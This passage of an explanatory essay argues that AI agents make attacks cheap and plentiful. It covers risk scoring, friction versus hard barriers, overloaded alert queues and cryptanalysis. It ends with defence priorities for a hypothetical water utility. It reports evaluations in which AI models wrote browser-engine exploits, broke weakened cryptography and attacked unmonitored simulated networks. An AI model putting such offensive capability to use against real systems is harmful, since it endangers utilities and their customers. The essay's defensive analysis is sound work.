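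The meaning of "simple means" has also changed. A guide for PLCnext, a control platform from the German manufacturer Phoenix Contact, describes the level 2 attacker as any internet user with generic skills and no detailed knowledge of the plant, often using automated tools. This still fairly describes someone running ARTEX, but ARTEX does far more than the automated tools of ten years ago. ISASecure, which certifies industrial products against the standard, acknowledges in its guide that attackers' means, resources, skills and motivation have increased significantly. The protections listed for level 2 don't change when attackers get better tools, so a plant can have all of them and still be vulnerable to the attackers that level 2 describes.

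Levels 3 and 4 have lost less, because precise sabotage still takes knowledge of the particular plant.

### An average that can hide a change

Many web developers use the risk rating published by OWASP, a non-profit that gives free advice on software security. They score eight factors from 0 to 9 and take the average as the likelihood of an attack. Four factors describe the attackers: their skill, their motive, the access they need and the size of the group. The other four are how easy the flaw is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how well known it is, and whether the defender would notice an attack. An average below 3 means a low likelihood, and 6 or more means a high one.

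A flaw in a public website might have likely attackers with some technical skill (3), a possible reward (4) and enough access (7), who could be anyone on the internet (9). The flaw is difficult to discover (3), difficult to exploit (3) and hidden (4), and the site keeps logs that nobody reviews (8). These scores average 5.1, which is medium. If AI agents can find and exploit the flaw, both "difficult" ratings become "automated tools available", each scoring 9, and the average rises to 6.6, which is high.

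OWASP's scheme can give that result without revision if someone answers its questions again, because "automated tools available" was always one of the answers. The score for the size of the attacker group can't rise, however, because the scheme measures size by who can reach the system and already gives anonymous internet users the maximum. That score would stay the same even if a hundred times as many of those users became able to attack the site.

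### Friction and hard barriers

These ratings treat effort as a single quantity, but two protections that require the same effort from a human attacker can differ greatly in how well they work against AI. Friction makes an attack slow, tedious or demanding but not impossible. A hard barrier, such as removing a service or using a sound cryptographic check, stops an attacker even if they have more time and ordinary skill.

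| What the defender wants | Friction | Hard barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Keep outsiders off an administration page | A web address that few people would guess | No connection from the internet |
| Make a stolen password useless | A code sent by text message, which a fraudster can persuade the victim to read out | A passkey, a cryptographic login that works only on the genuine site |
| Stop one broken device from exposing the rest | One key for all the devices, hidden deep in the chip | A different key in each device |
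| Prevent attacks through an unused function | Removing its button from the menu | Removing the function |

The difference is easiest to see in the attacker's average cost:

average cost = average number of tries needed × cost of each try.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in every 1,000 tries gets past a protection. A specialist who spends ten minutes on each try would need about 21 working days to make 1,000 tries, which would cost $21,000 at $1,000 a day. An agent that makes each try for a cent would cost $10. Guessing a 128-bit key takes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ tries on average, so even at a billionth of a cent per try, the attack would cost more than ten trillion times the world's annual economic output. No number of tries will work against a service that its owner has removed.

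In their account of Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues expect protections that work mainly by making an attack tedious to weaken most. The software security researcher Mathias Payer is blunter, writing in his Nebelwelt post *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* that AI agents "render tedious mitigations useless". He argues that an agent can try an exploit, see why it failed and improve it without help. A human can do that too, but every round takes an expert's time.

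In one experiment, Anthropic showed its models flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, and asked for working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, released two months later, produced 181 and came close in 29 more cases. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws, and the exploits worked only on the JavaScript engine run by itself, without the sandbox that confines web pages in a real browser. The result is therefore good evidence about how hard it is to write exploits, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to break into someone's computer.

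Mythos Preview failed against another kind of protection, the software that cloud companies use to keep customers apart when they share a computer. It found a memory flaw in this software that might have let one customer interfere with the shared machine, but it couldn't turn the flaw into a working exploit. One failure by an April 2026 model can't establish that this separation is a hard barrier, but it is evidence that measures that slow attackers down aren't all useless.

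Friction also remains more useful when the defender controls the pace of an attack. The Common Criteria handbook works through the example of a login number with four to six digits, none repeated. If the user picks four digits and avoids simple sequences, there are 5,026 possibilities. The terminal accepts at most 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. Typing 2,513 numbers would deter most people, but a program could do it for them. AI can't make the terminal accept guesses any faster, though, so the attacker would have to find more terminals. With 100, the average falls to 25 minutes. With eight digits under the same rules, the average would be 630 days at one terminal and about six days at 100.

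Hard barriers differ from other defences in that a correctly built one doesn't get weaker as attackers become more patient. They can still fail in practice because someone installs them badly or leaves a way round them. The private mobile network in Poland was supposed to be a hard barrier, but an intruder reached it from a wind farm.

### Alert queues sized for a few intruders

Defences that make an attack tedious have always helped defenders detect it, too. An attacker who has to make 1,000 tries leaves traces, and somebody may stop him before he succeeds, but only if people have time to look at those traces.

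Security teams have assumed that most attackers would get stuck for lack of expertise, and that occasional reviews would catch the few serious ones who didn't. Irregular expects these assumptions to be the first thing to fail inside organisations. As attacks increase, so do alerts, and each alert takes an analyst's time whether or not the attack succeeds.

A small increase in alerts can cause a large delay. Suppose an organisation always has one analyst on duty and each alert takes her 20 minutes on average, so that she can clear three an hour. If alerts arrive at random, the standard formula for such a queue gives

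average time until an alert is cleared = 1 / (alerts she can clear per hour − alerts arriving per hour).

At 2.5 alerts an hour, the average delay is two hours. At 2.9, only 16% more, it is ten hours. At more than three an hour, the queue grows without limit. An AI agent that issues a command every second or two could finish its work in any of these cases, but it would have far longer in the last.

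Security teams cope with large numbers of alerts by ignoring those that seldom matter. Suppose a team receives 20,000 low-priority alerts a year and only two come from a serious intruder. Reading them all would take more than 3,300 hours for each intruder found, so the team sensibly leaves them unread. If serious intrusions increased tenfold and the number of alerts hardly changed, finding each intruder would take about 330 hours, and reading the alerts might well be worthwhile. But the team would not learn of the increase from the alerts it does read. A patching rule based on past attacks has the same weakness.

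Attackers can also flood a product's queue of security alarms on purpose. The Common Criteria handbook tells evaluators to consider what the product does when somebody saturates this queue or fills the audit log. The handbook treats this as a test of the equipment, and no laboratory tests how many alarms the person reading them can handle.

Most measurements of AI hacking ability leave out whether a defender would notice the attack. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported in April 2026 that AISI found Mythos Preview couldn't reliably attack hardened networks without human help. A month later, a newer version completed The Last Ones, one of AISI's two simulated networks, in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Nobody was watching those networks, so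 the tests don't measure how often a defender would have caught the model. An organisation with an overloaded analyst is closer to these conditions than one with enough staff to monitor its network.

### Cryptography as a test case

Sound cryptography is the standard example of a hard barrier. Trying every key is hopeless, but for almost every algorithm in use, nobody has proved that there is no mathematical shortcut. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because capable people have tried for years to break it and failed.

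Confidence in a home-made cryptographic scheme depends on how few people can do original work on breaking ciphers. In Irregular's hacking test Spell Bound, the target checks digital signatures with an unusual, disguised scheme. To forge a signature, a model has to work out the hidden mathematics and find the mistake in it. Irregular says that tasks like this separated AI models from experts until recently. However, a home-made scheme that few people have studied was always a poor barrier, and cryptographers advise against using one.

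Established algorithms are a harder test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two results from Mythos Preview. One was a much better attack on HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Post-quantum schemes are meant to withstand future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other sped up an existing attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. The weakened form scrambles the data in seven rounds, while full AES with a 128-bit key uses ten. Neither result affected any system in use.

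Outsiders can check some results of this kind much more easily than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the key. An attack that is slightly faster than earlier ones but still far too slow to run, like the one on AES, needs a proof. A computer can check the proof, but an expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

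On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they were always there and a software patch cannot fix them. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

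The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reads this as strong evidence that no collapse of cryptography is imminent. The companies have still sped up their own move to the new standards. They had planned to take several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

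Outsiders cannot judge how bad the weaknesses are without more detail, because "no immediate threat" rules out the worst cases but still covers a very wide range. Cryptographers call an attack a weakness if it beats the best known method by any clear margin. Cutting the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹²⁰ would make an attack 256 times faster, but a million machines doing a trillion steps a second each would still need about 42 billion years. Cutting it to 2⁴⁰ would let one such machine finish in about a second.

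US officials seem to have described the danger in two ways. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The same day, three federal bodies, including the agency, issued a statement saying there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true because a spy who records encrypted messages today can keep them until a better attack exists, which matters little for a shopping order but a great deal for a secret that has to last 30 years.

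It is unclear from the announcement whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, a third group could probably find them too, and secrecy will give defenders only limited time. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

As far as anyone has said publicly, ordinary criminals still can't break the encryption on a message. But experts' failure to break an algorithm is now weaker evidence that it is sound, because those experts were few and worked at human speed. The evidence is also weaker for the post-quantum standards, which have had fewer years of attack than the algorithms they replace. These particular weaknesses don't affect the new standards, but others might. In a passage reposted by Willison (2026), Green argues that AI has become good at cryptanalysis at the best possible moment, while the world is still moving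 to the new algorithms. He hopes that if they survive, people will have real confidence in the mathematical problems behind them.

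## How to reorder defences when attackers are plentiful

Cheap attacks seldom call for new kinds of protection, but they change which weaknesses an organisation should deal with first. A priority list from 2022 probably has the most valuable and best-known systems at the top. At the bottom are the ones staff thought no attacker would bother with, and AI agents are good at finding those. An organisation can redo its list in five steps:

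1. List everything it protects weakly because "nobody would bother", including equipment that suppliers installed.
2. For each item, name the scarce thing that kept attackers away: people, skill, time, knowledge or a way to profit.
3. Ask whether AI supplies that thing. If it doesn't, the item can stay where it is.
4. Rank the rest by whether a stranger can reach them from the internet and by what a break-in would open up. How famous the organisation is shouldn't count.
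5. Starting at the top, remove the weakness or put a hard barrier in front of it. Add friction only where neither is possible.

Step 4 leaves out how well known an organisation is because AI tools let attackers choose targets by what is exposed and vulnerable instead. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) warns that this puts organisations of every size at greater risk. Step 4 keeps only two of the four factors in CISA's patching directive, exposure to the internet and the control an attacker gains, because the other two depend on what attackers can do this year.

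The answers to step 3 go out of date as models improve, so a "no" from the spring may be wrong by December. An organisation should repeat the exercise at least twice a year.

### A town water utility

A hypothetical utility supplies 12,000 people and has two IT staff, who also look after the printers. They check the building and find six things that nobody had thought worth protecting well.

| Weak spot | What kept attackers away | Does AI supply it? |
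|---|---|---|
| Pump controllers that obey any command, with a mobile modem that lets a contractor read them from home | Few people knew the protocol | Yes. It supplies less knowledge of the plant, but random damage needs little |
| A helpdesk program with a few hundred users worldwide, open to the internet | Nobody had read its code | Yes |
| A remote-access gateway whose maker stopped issuing updates in 2025 | Someone had to find a flaw and build an exploit | Yes |
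| Staff logins that rely on codes sent by text message | Tricking each employee took a fraudster's time | Mostly |
| A billing program from 1998 on the office network | Its old language, and little to gain from each customer | Partly, since an attacker has to get into the network first |
| A poor lock on a remote pumping station | Someone had to drive there | No |

The staff can leave the lock until later and give each of the other items two marks. The first, reach, is 3 if anyone on the internet can connect to the item, 2 if an attacker must break into something else first, and 1 if the attacker must get past two or more other protections. The second is 3 if a break-in would give access to physical equipment or most of the network, 2 if it would expose a lot of private data, and 1 if it would lead nowhere else. They multiply the two marks and start with the highest score, choosing the quickest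 fix when items tie. They also score the public website, which was first on the old list because the whole town would see any vandalism.

| Item | Reach × what it opens | Old rank | New rank | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump controllers | 3 × 3 = 9 | 6 | 1 | Unplug the modem and save a clean copy of each controller's program |
| Helpdesk program | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 | 2 | Switch it off and take requests by phone |
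| Remote-access gateway | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 | 3 | Replace it with a supported one that requires security keys |
| Staff logins | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 | 4 | Give security keys to the two administrators, then to everyone |
| Billing program | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 | 5 | Let only the billing office's computers connect to it |
| Public website | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 | 6 | Leave it to the company that hosts it, with automatic updates on |

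The helpdesk program scores as high as the pumps because staff use it to take control of any office computer. The marks don't cover how skilled an attacker would have to be. They are crude, and changing one from 3 to 2 can move an item several places, but assigning them makes the staff argue about the right questions.

Each repair changes the list. With the modem gone, an attacker can reach the pumps only through the office network, so the pumps' reach falls to 2 and their score to 6. Separating the two networks would lower the score to 3. The first action takes an hour and the second an afternoon. Without the modem, the contractor has to visit to read the pumps, and if that costs $150 a week, removing it costs the utility $7,800 a year. He can work from home again once the new gateway is installed.

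### Taking services off the internet

The utility is invented, but attackers have targeted real ones with similar modems. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports attacks in July on more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in at least 12 US states, including 30 systems in Minnesota. The attackers most often targeted controllers connected directly to mobile modems, often with factory-set or weak passwords. Jones's *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (2026) reports that investigators suspect groups linked to Iran.

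CISA (2026) says in its 30 July bulletin that the intruders changed passwords to lock operators out and disconnected controllers by changing their network addresses. Some utilities told customers to boil their water and ran their plants by hand for long periods. CISA later said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, which is hard to reconcile with its own bulletin unless "significant" means a loss of water supply.

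CISA's first recommendation is to disconnect the controllers from the internet. The evidence for this is better than for most security measures, since these attackers had no other way in. It is also cheap, and it works against skilled attackers as well as unskilled ones. A utility that only changed its passwords would still expose any flaws in the controller's firmware to the internet.

Finding the modems is harder than unplugging them. CISA warns that, even at utilities with good security, operators, suppliers and installers have fitted modems that appear in no records and don't show up in routine scans. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes a guide that CISA published in August to help owners find such equipment. A utility might also check its mobile phone bills for SIM cards that no employee carries.

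Some services have to stay reachable because that is their purpose. While investigating suspected AI attacks on government networks, Canada warned that public websites could go offline (Markovic, 2026, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*). A government can't treat a benefits website the way a utility can treat a helpdesk, so the website will need the protections below.

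### Separating networks

A break-in at one computer shouldn't give an attacker access to the rest. At the invented utility, the office and the pumps share a network because the manager likes to see the reservoir level on her screen. A data diode, a device that physically passes data in only one direction, would still let her see the level but would block any command from the office to the pumps.

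Most organisations can't separate everything this strictly. They use firewalls, which need rules about who may connect to what, and those rules weaken as people add exceptions. Irregular thinks the best use of AI in defence is to keep such proven controls in place, for example by spotting risky changes early and testing systems continuously. That seems sensible, though Irregular offers no measurements.

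The evidence that separation works comes from individual cases. DIVD credits its divided network with limiting the damage. In Poland, an intruder moved from a wind farm to a heating plant through a private network that let any device contact any other. In April, CISA (2026) and four other US departments and agencies published a guide to zero trust for industrial systems. Under zero trust, a system checks every request, including those from inside the network. Many old controllers can't do that, so the owner has to put newer equipment in front of them to check requests.

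### Logins that a fraudster can't relay

An attacker can talk an employee into reading out a text-message code, but not a passkey or security key. The key signs a fresh challenge together with the address of the site requesting the login, so the real site will reject a signature collected by a fake one.

In 2019 Google and two American universities published a study of attacks on Google accounts. Text-message codes stopped all automated login attempts, 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. Security keys stopped all three kinds. The 24% of targeted attacks that got past the codes used to matter to few people, because each one took a person's time. If an AI agent can research an employee and keep up a conversation with her, many more people will face targeted attacks.

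In 2022, fraudsters sent text messages to staff at more than 130 companies. Three employees at Cloudflare, which protects websites, typed their passwords into a fake page, but the attackers couldn't log in because Cloudflare also required a physical key. The same campaign succeeded at Twilio, a communications company.

Two $30 keys for each of 30 employees would cost the utility $1,800. But the keys would not have stopped the intruder at DIVD, because the helpdesk flaws let him take over sessions that users had already opened. They also do little good if the helpdesk will give a convincing caller a new login over the phone.

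### Automatic updates and unsupported devices

The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, so computers that updated themselves were safe. Automatic updates also suit small teams because they take almost no work. But a faulty update reaches everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024, and so does a malicious one. In 2020 Russian spies hid their code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

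More attackers can tip the balance between these risks. Suppose the utility installs 100 updates a year, one in 200 causes an outage, and an outage costs $20,000. Installing everything at once then costs $10,000 a year on average. Waiting a month would avoid most of those outages, because other people would find the bad updates first, but it leaves known flaws open. If a break-in costs $300,000 and waiting adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of one, waiting costs $6,000 and is the better choice. If it adds 10 points, waiting costs $30,000. The two policies cost the same at 3.3 points. (All the figures are invented.)

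The utility can update its systems on different schedules. Browsers and office computers can update themselves immediately, because staff can work around a broken laptop for a day. The gateway should follow within a day or two, after a short test. The controllers can wait for planned maintenance if nobody can reach them from outside, which is another benefit of unplugging the modem.

A device that no longer gets updates must be removed, even if it still works well. The US directive on such devices sets removal deadlines of 12 and 18 months. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate*, agencies must also have a process within 24 months for finding devices that will lose support in the coming year and removing them before they do. A utility can copy this at no cost by writing the end-of-support date next to each device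 on its inventory and putting the replacement in that year's budget.

### Fewer flaws in the code

Software makers can prevent some flaws altogether. Languages such as C let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, a mistake behind many of the worst vulnerabilities. Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out most mistakes of this kind. Google says their share of Android's vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025.

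Google got this result mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. That is encouraging for companies that can't afford to rewrite everything, but it helps less with code that nobody is adding to, such as an old router's firmware. It also doesn't prevent mistakes unrelated to memory. Agents found hundreds of critical flaws in WordPress plug-ins, which are mostly written in PHP, a language that already manages memory. A plug-in rewritten in a memory-safe language can therefore still let strangers read a site's bookings.

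AI systems can also write repairs for existing code. The best controlled test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which ended in August 2025. In the final, systems built by seven teams had to find and repair flaws in 54 million lines of open-source code without human help. The organisers had planted 70 flaws. Together the systems found 54 of them (77%) and correctly repaired 43 (61%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and supplied repairs for 11 of those. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

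The systems repaired about four in five of the planted flaws they found. The contest was easier than real life because the organisers supplied ways to run and test each program, and no volunteer had to read the patch and decide whether to accept it. But models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so in that respect the figures are probably too low. DARPA had the finalists publish their systems as free software.

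Repairing the billing program is therefore a reasonable second-year project for the invented utility. The firm that wrote the program closed long ago but left the source code. A model could look for flaws and draft repairs, and the staff could run the repaired version alongside the old one for a month to check whether the bills match.

### Answering alerts at night

Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays and sickness. The utility has two people. If an analyst costs $100,000 a year, running its own round-the-clock watch would cost about $500,000 a year.

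Fifty utilities could share the same five people for $10,000 per utility. If each utility produces one alert a day and the analyst on duty can clear three an hour, the standard queueing formula gives an average delay of about an hour. At two alerts a day each, alerts would arrive faster than the analyst could clear them, and the queue would keep growing. A shared service therefore works only if its members first get rid of the equipment that sets off most of the alerts.

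A faster option is to let software cut off a computer as soon as a serious alert appears. At DIVD, where an alert went unread for seven hours, this would have reduced the intruder's time inside from almost 28 hours to 16 minutes. An agent can still run nearly 700 commands in that time. An automatic cut-off is fine for an office laptop, where a false alarm interrupts someone's work for a morning, but it is too risky for a computer that controls a chlorine pump.

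An organisation also can't count on hiring experts after an attack. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) gives the example of Greg Davison, whom victims of AI-assisted break-ins phoned over one weekend in November. He tried to pass the work to specialist response firms, but those he contacted were already fully booked. And attacks won't always be as easy to detect as they are now. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers exploring Siemens controllers disguised their AI-written scripts as ordinary monitoring tools.

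### What the agencies advise

In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber-security agencies, from Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, signed a joint statement urging organisations to expose less, patch faster, deal with legacy systems, strengthen logins and prepare for incidents. They wrote that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". The Dutch agency, which is outside the alliance, also judges that existing measures remain effective.

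The agencies differ more in emphasis. Britain's NCSC talks most about a coming "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that it advises organisations to start with devices at the edge of the network and work inwards. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, thinks patching faster will help organisations only up to a point and wants fewer systems on the internet, according to Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*. Computer Weekly reports that the agency asks technology firms for memory-safe code and recommends that users get a Cyber Essentials certificate. That scheme allows 14 days to install critical fixes, which looks long for an internet-facing system compared with the three days that CISA allows US agencies for the worst flaws.

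Canada gives the most guidance on what to do during an attack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) tells organisations to decide in advance who may cut off an account or a network, and to practise for incidents that unfold within hours. The Centre's *Frontier artificial intelligence* adds that operators of critical infrastructure may have to run for long periods without any outside connection. In the report that YAC News quotes, the Dutch agency warns that defenders have less time to intervene, or none, which if true would make a plan that begins with a meeting too slow.

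The US advice here is the most specific of the four and the only one with binding deadlines, though these cover only federal agencies. CISA's directive (2026) lets agencies defer lower-risk fixes, whereas Canada suggests checking daily that everything is running the latest version, with less testing before updates. The utility can follow both. Automatic updates would keep its office computers current, as Canada recommends, without using staff time, and CISA's directive is a better guide for the few systems that a person has to update.

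### Who could pay

Many of the first steps cost little. EPA, the US environmental regulator, which also oversees drinking water, says improvements often depend more on changing procedures than on buying expensive equipment. But a utility with no IT staff can't change procedures it doesn't understand. Even a utility with enough money may underinvest in security, because it keeps whatever it saves while its customers bear the consequences of an attack, such as having to boil their water.

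Vendors are the obvious people to ask for fixes, since they can correct a mistake once for all their customers. According to WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT*, the FBI noted after the July attacks that victims had similar set-ups supplied by third parties. If one installer fitted the same modem in 40 towns, it could work through a list of those sites and fix a problem that each utility might overlook. From December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to make manufacturers fix flaws in most connected products for at least five years. Buyers will pay for this through higher prices, but at least the cost will be shared among all of them. The law can't help when a manufacturer has gone out of business, and it rightly asks little of volunteers who give their code away.

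Cloud and internet providers could take over security work that small customers do badly. In the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman argues for moving responsibility from individual operators to professional organisations. His best example is the firewall. Worms such as Conficker largely disappeared once computers and internet providers included one by default, and nobody had to persuade millions of people to learn about the technology. But the 82 Flemish councils lost their residents' data through a shared supplier. Handing security to a provider makes sense only if the provider is better at it than its customers were, which customers can rarely judge.

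Insurers already ask applicants about logins and patching, and they could also inspect applicants' systems. American boiler insurers inspected boilers in the nineteenth century because inspections cost less than paying for explosions. But an insurer cares about the losses it may have to pay for, which may not include the disruption to a customer. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has also required cyber policies to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks, so a water utility's insurer may not be concerned about an attack by Iran.

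That leaves the state, which has the best reason to pay where the harm falls on people who had no say. The EPA says it directly eliminated 350 vulnerabilities at water systems in 2025. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so this work reached at most 0.7% of them. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky call for federal support, with stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. Hands-on help is the right priority because written guidance is of little use to a town where nobody has time to read it.

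Public money also suits open-source software, which no single user has enough reason to pay for. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has paid for work on curl, for example. Maintainers now have more vulnerability reports than they can handle, so a government that wants safer code should pay people to check and apply fixes before it pays them to look for more vulnerabilities.

### Whether this is only basic hygiene

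Security managers have been giving most of this advice for twenty years. Attackers got into water systems in both 2023 and 2026 by using passwords that installers had never changed. The Canadian agency says that agentic AI makes established practices more important, not obsolete.

Most organisations never fixed every weakness, and while attackers were scarce that was often a reasonable choice. Suppose a company has 50 ways in from the internet, ten of them badly protected, and an intruder has the patience to try five at random. He has a 69% chance of finding a bad one. If the company repairs nine of the ten, his chance falls to 10%, and the company can reasonably stop there. An AI agent tries all 50, so it gets in even if only one weak point remains. The nine repairs don't keep it out, though they may delay it.

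This brings back something close to the textbook rule that Herley rejected, and still nobody can close every gap. But defenders can reduce the number of gaps they have to check. Two IT staff can't keep 50 entry points in perfect order, but they might manage five. The procedure therefore starts with removal, and the utility should switch off its helpdesk program even if nobody has ever found a flaw in it.

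Some traditional security practices also deserve less effort than they get. Training staff to spot fraudulent emails by their bad grammar made sense when fraudsters wrote badly, and moving a login page to an unusual address kept out attackers who gave up easily. A two-person team would do more good by spending those hours looking for overlooked ways into the network, such as a forgotten modem.
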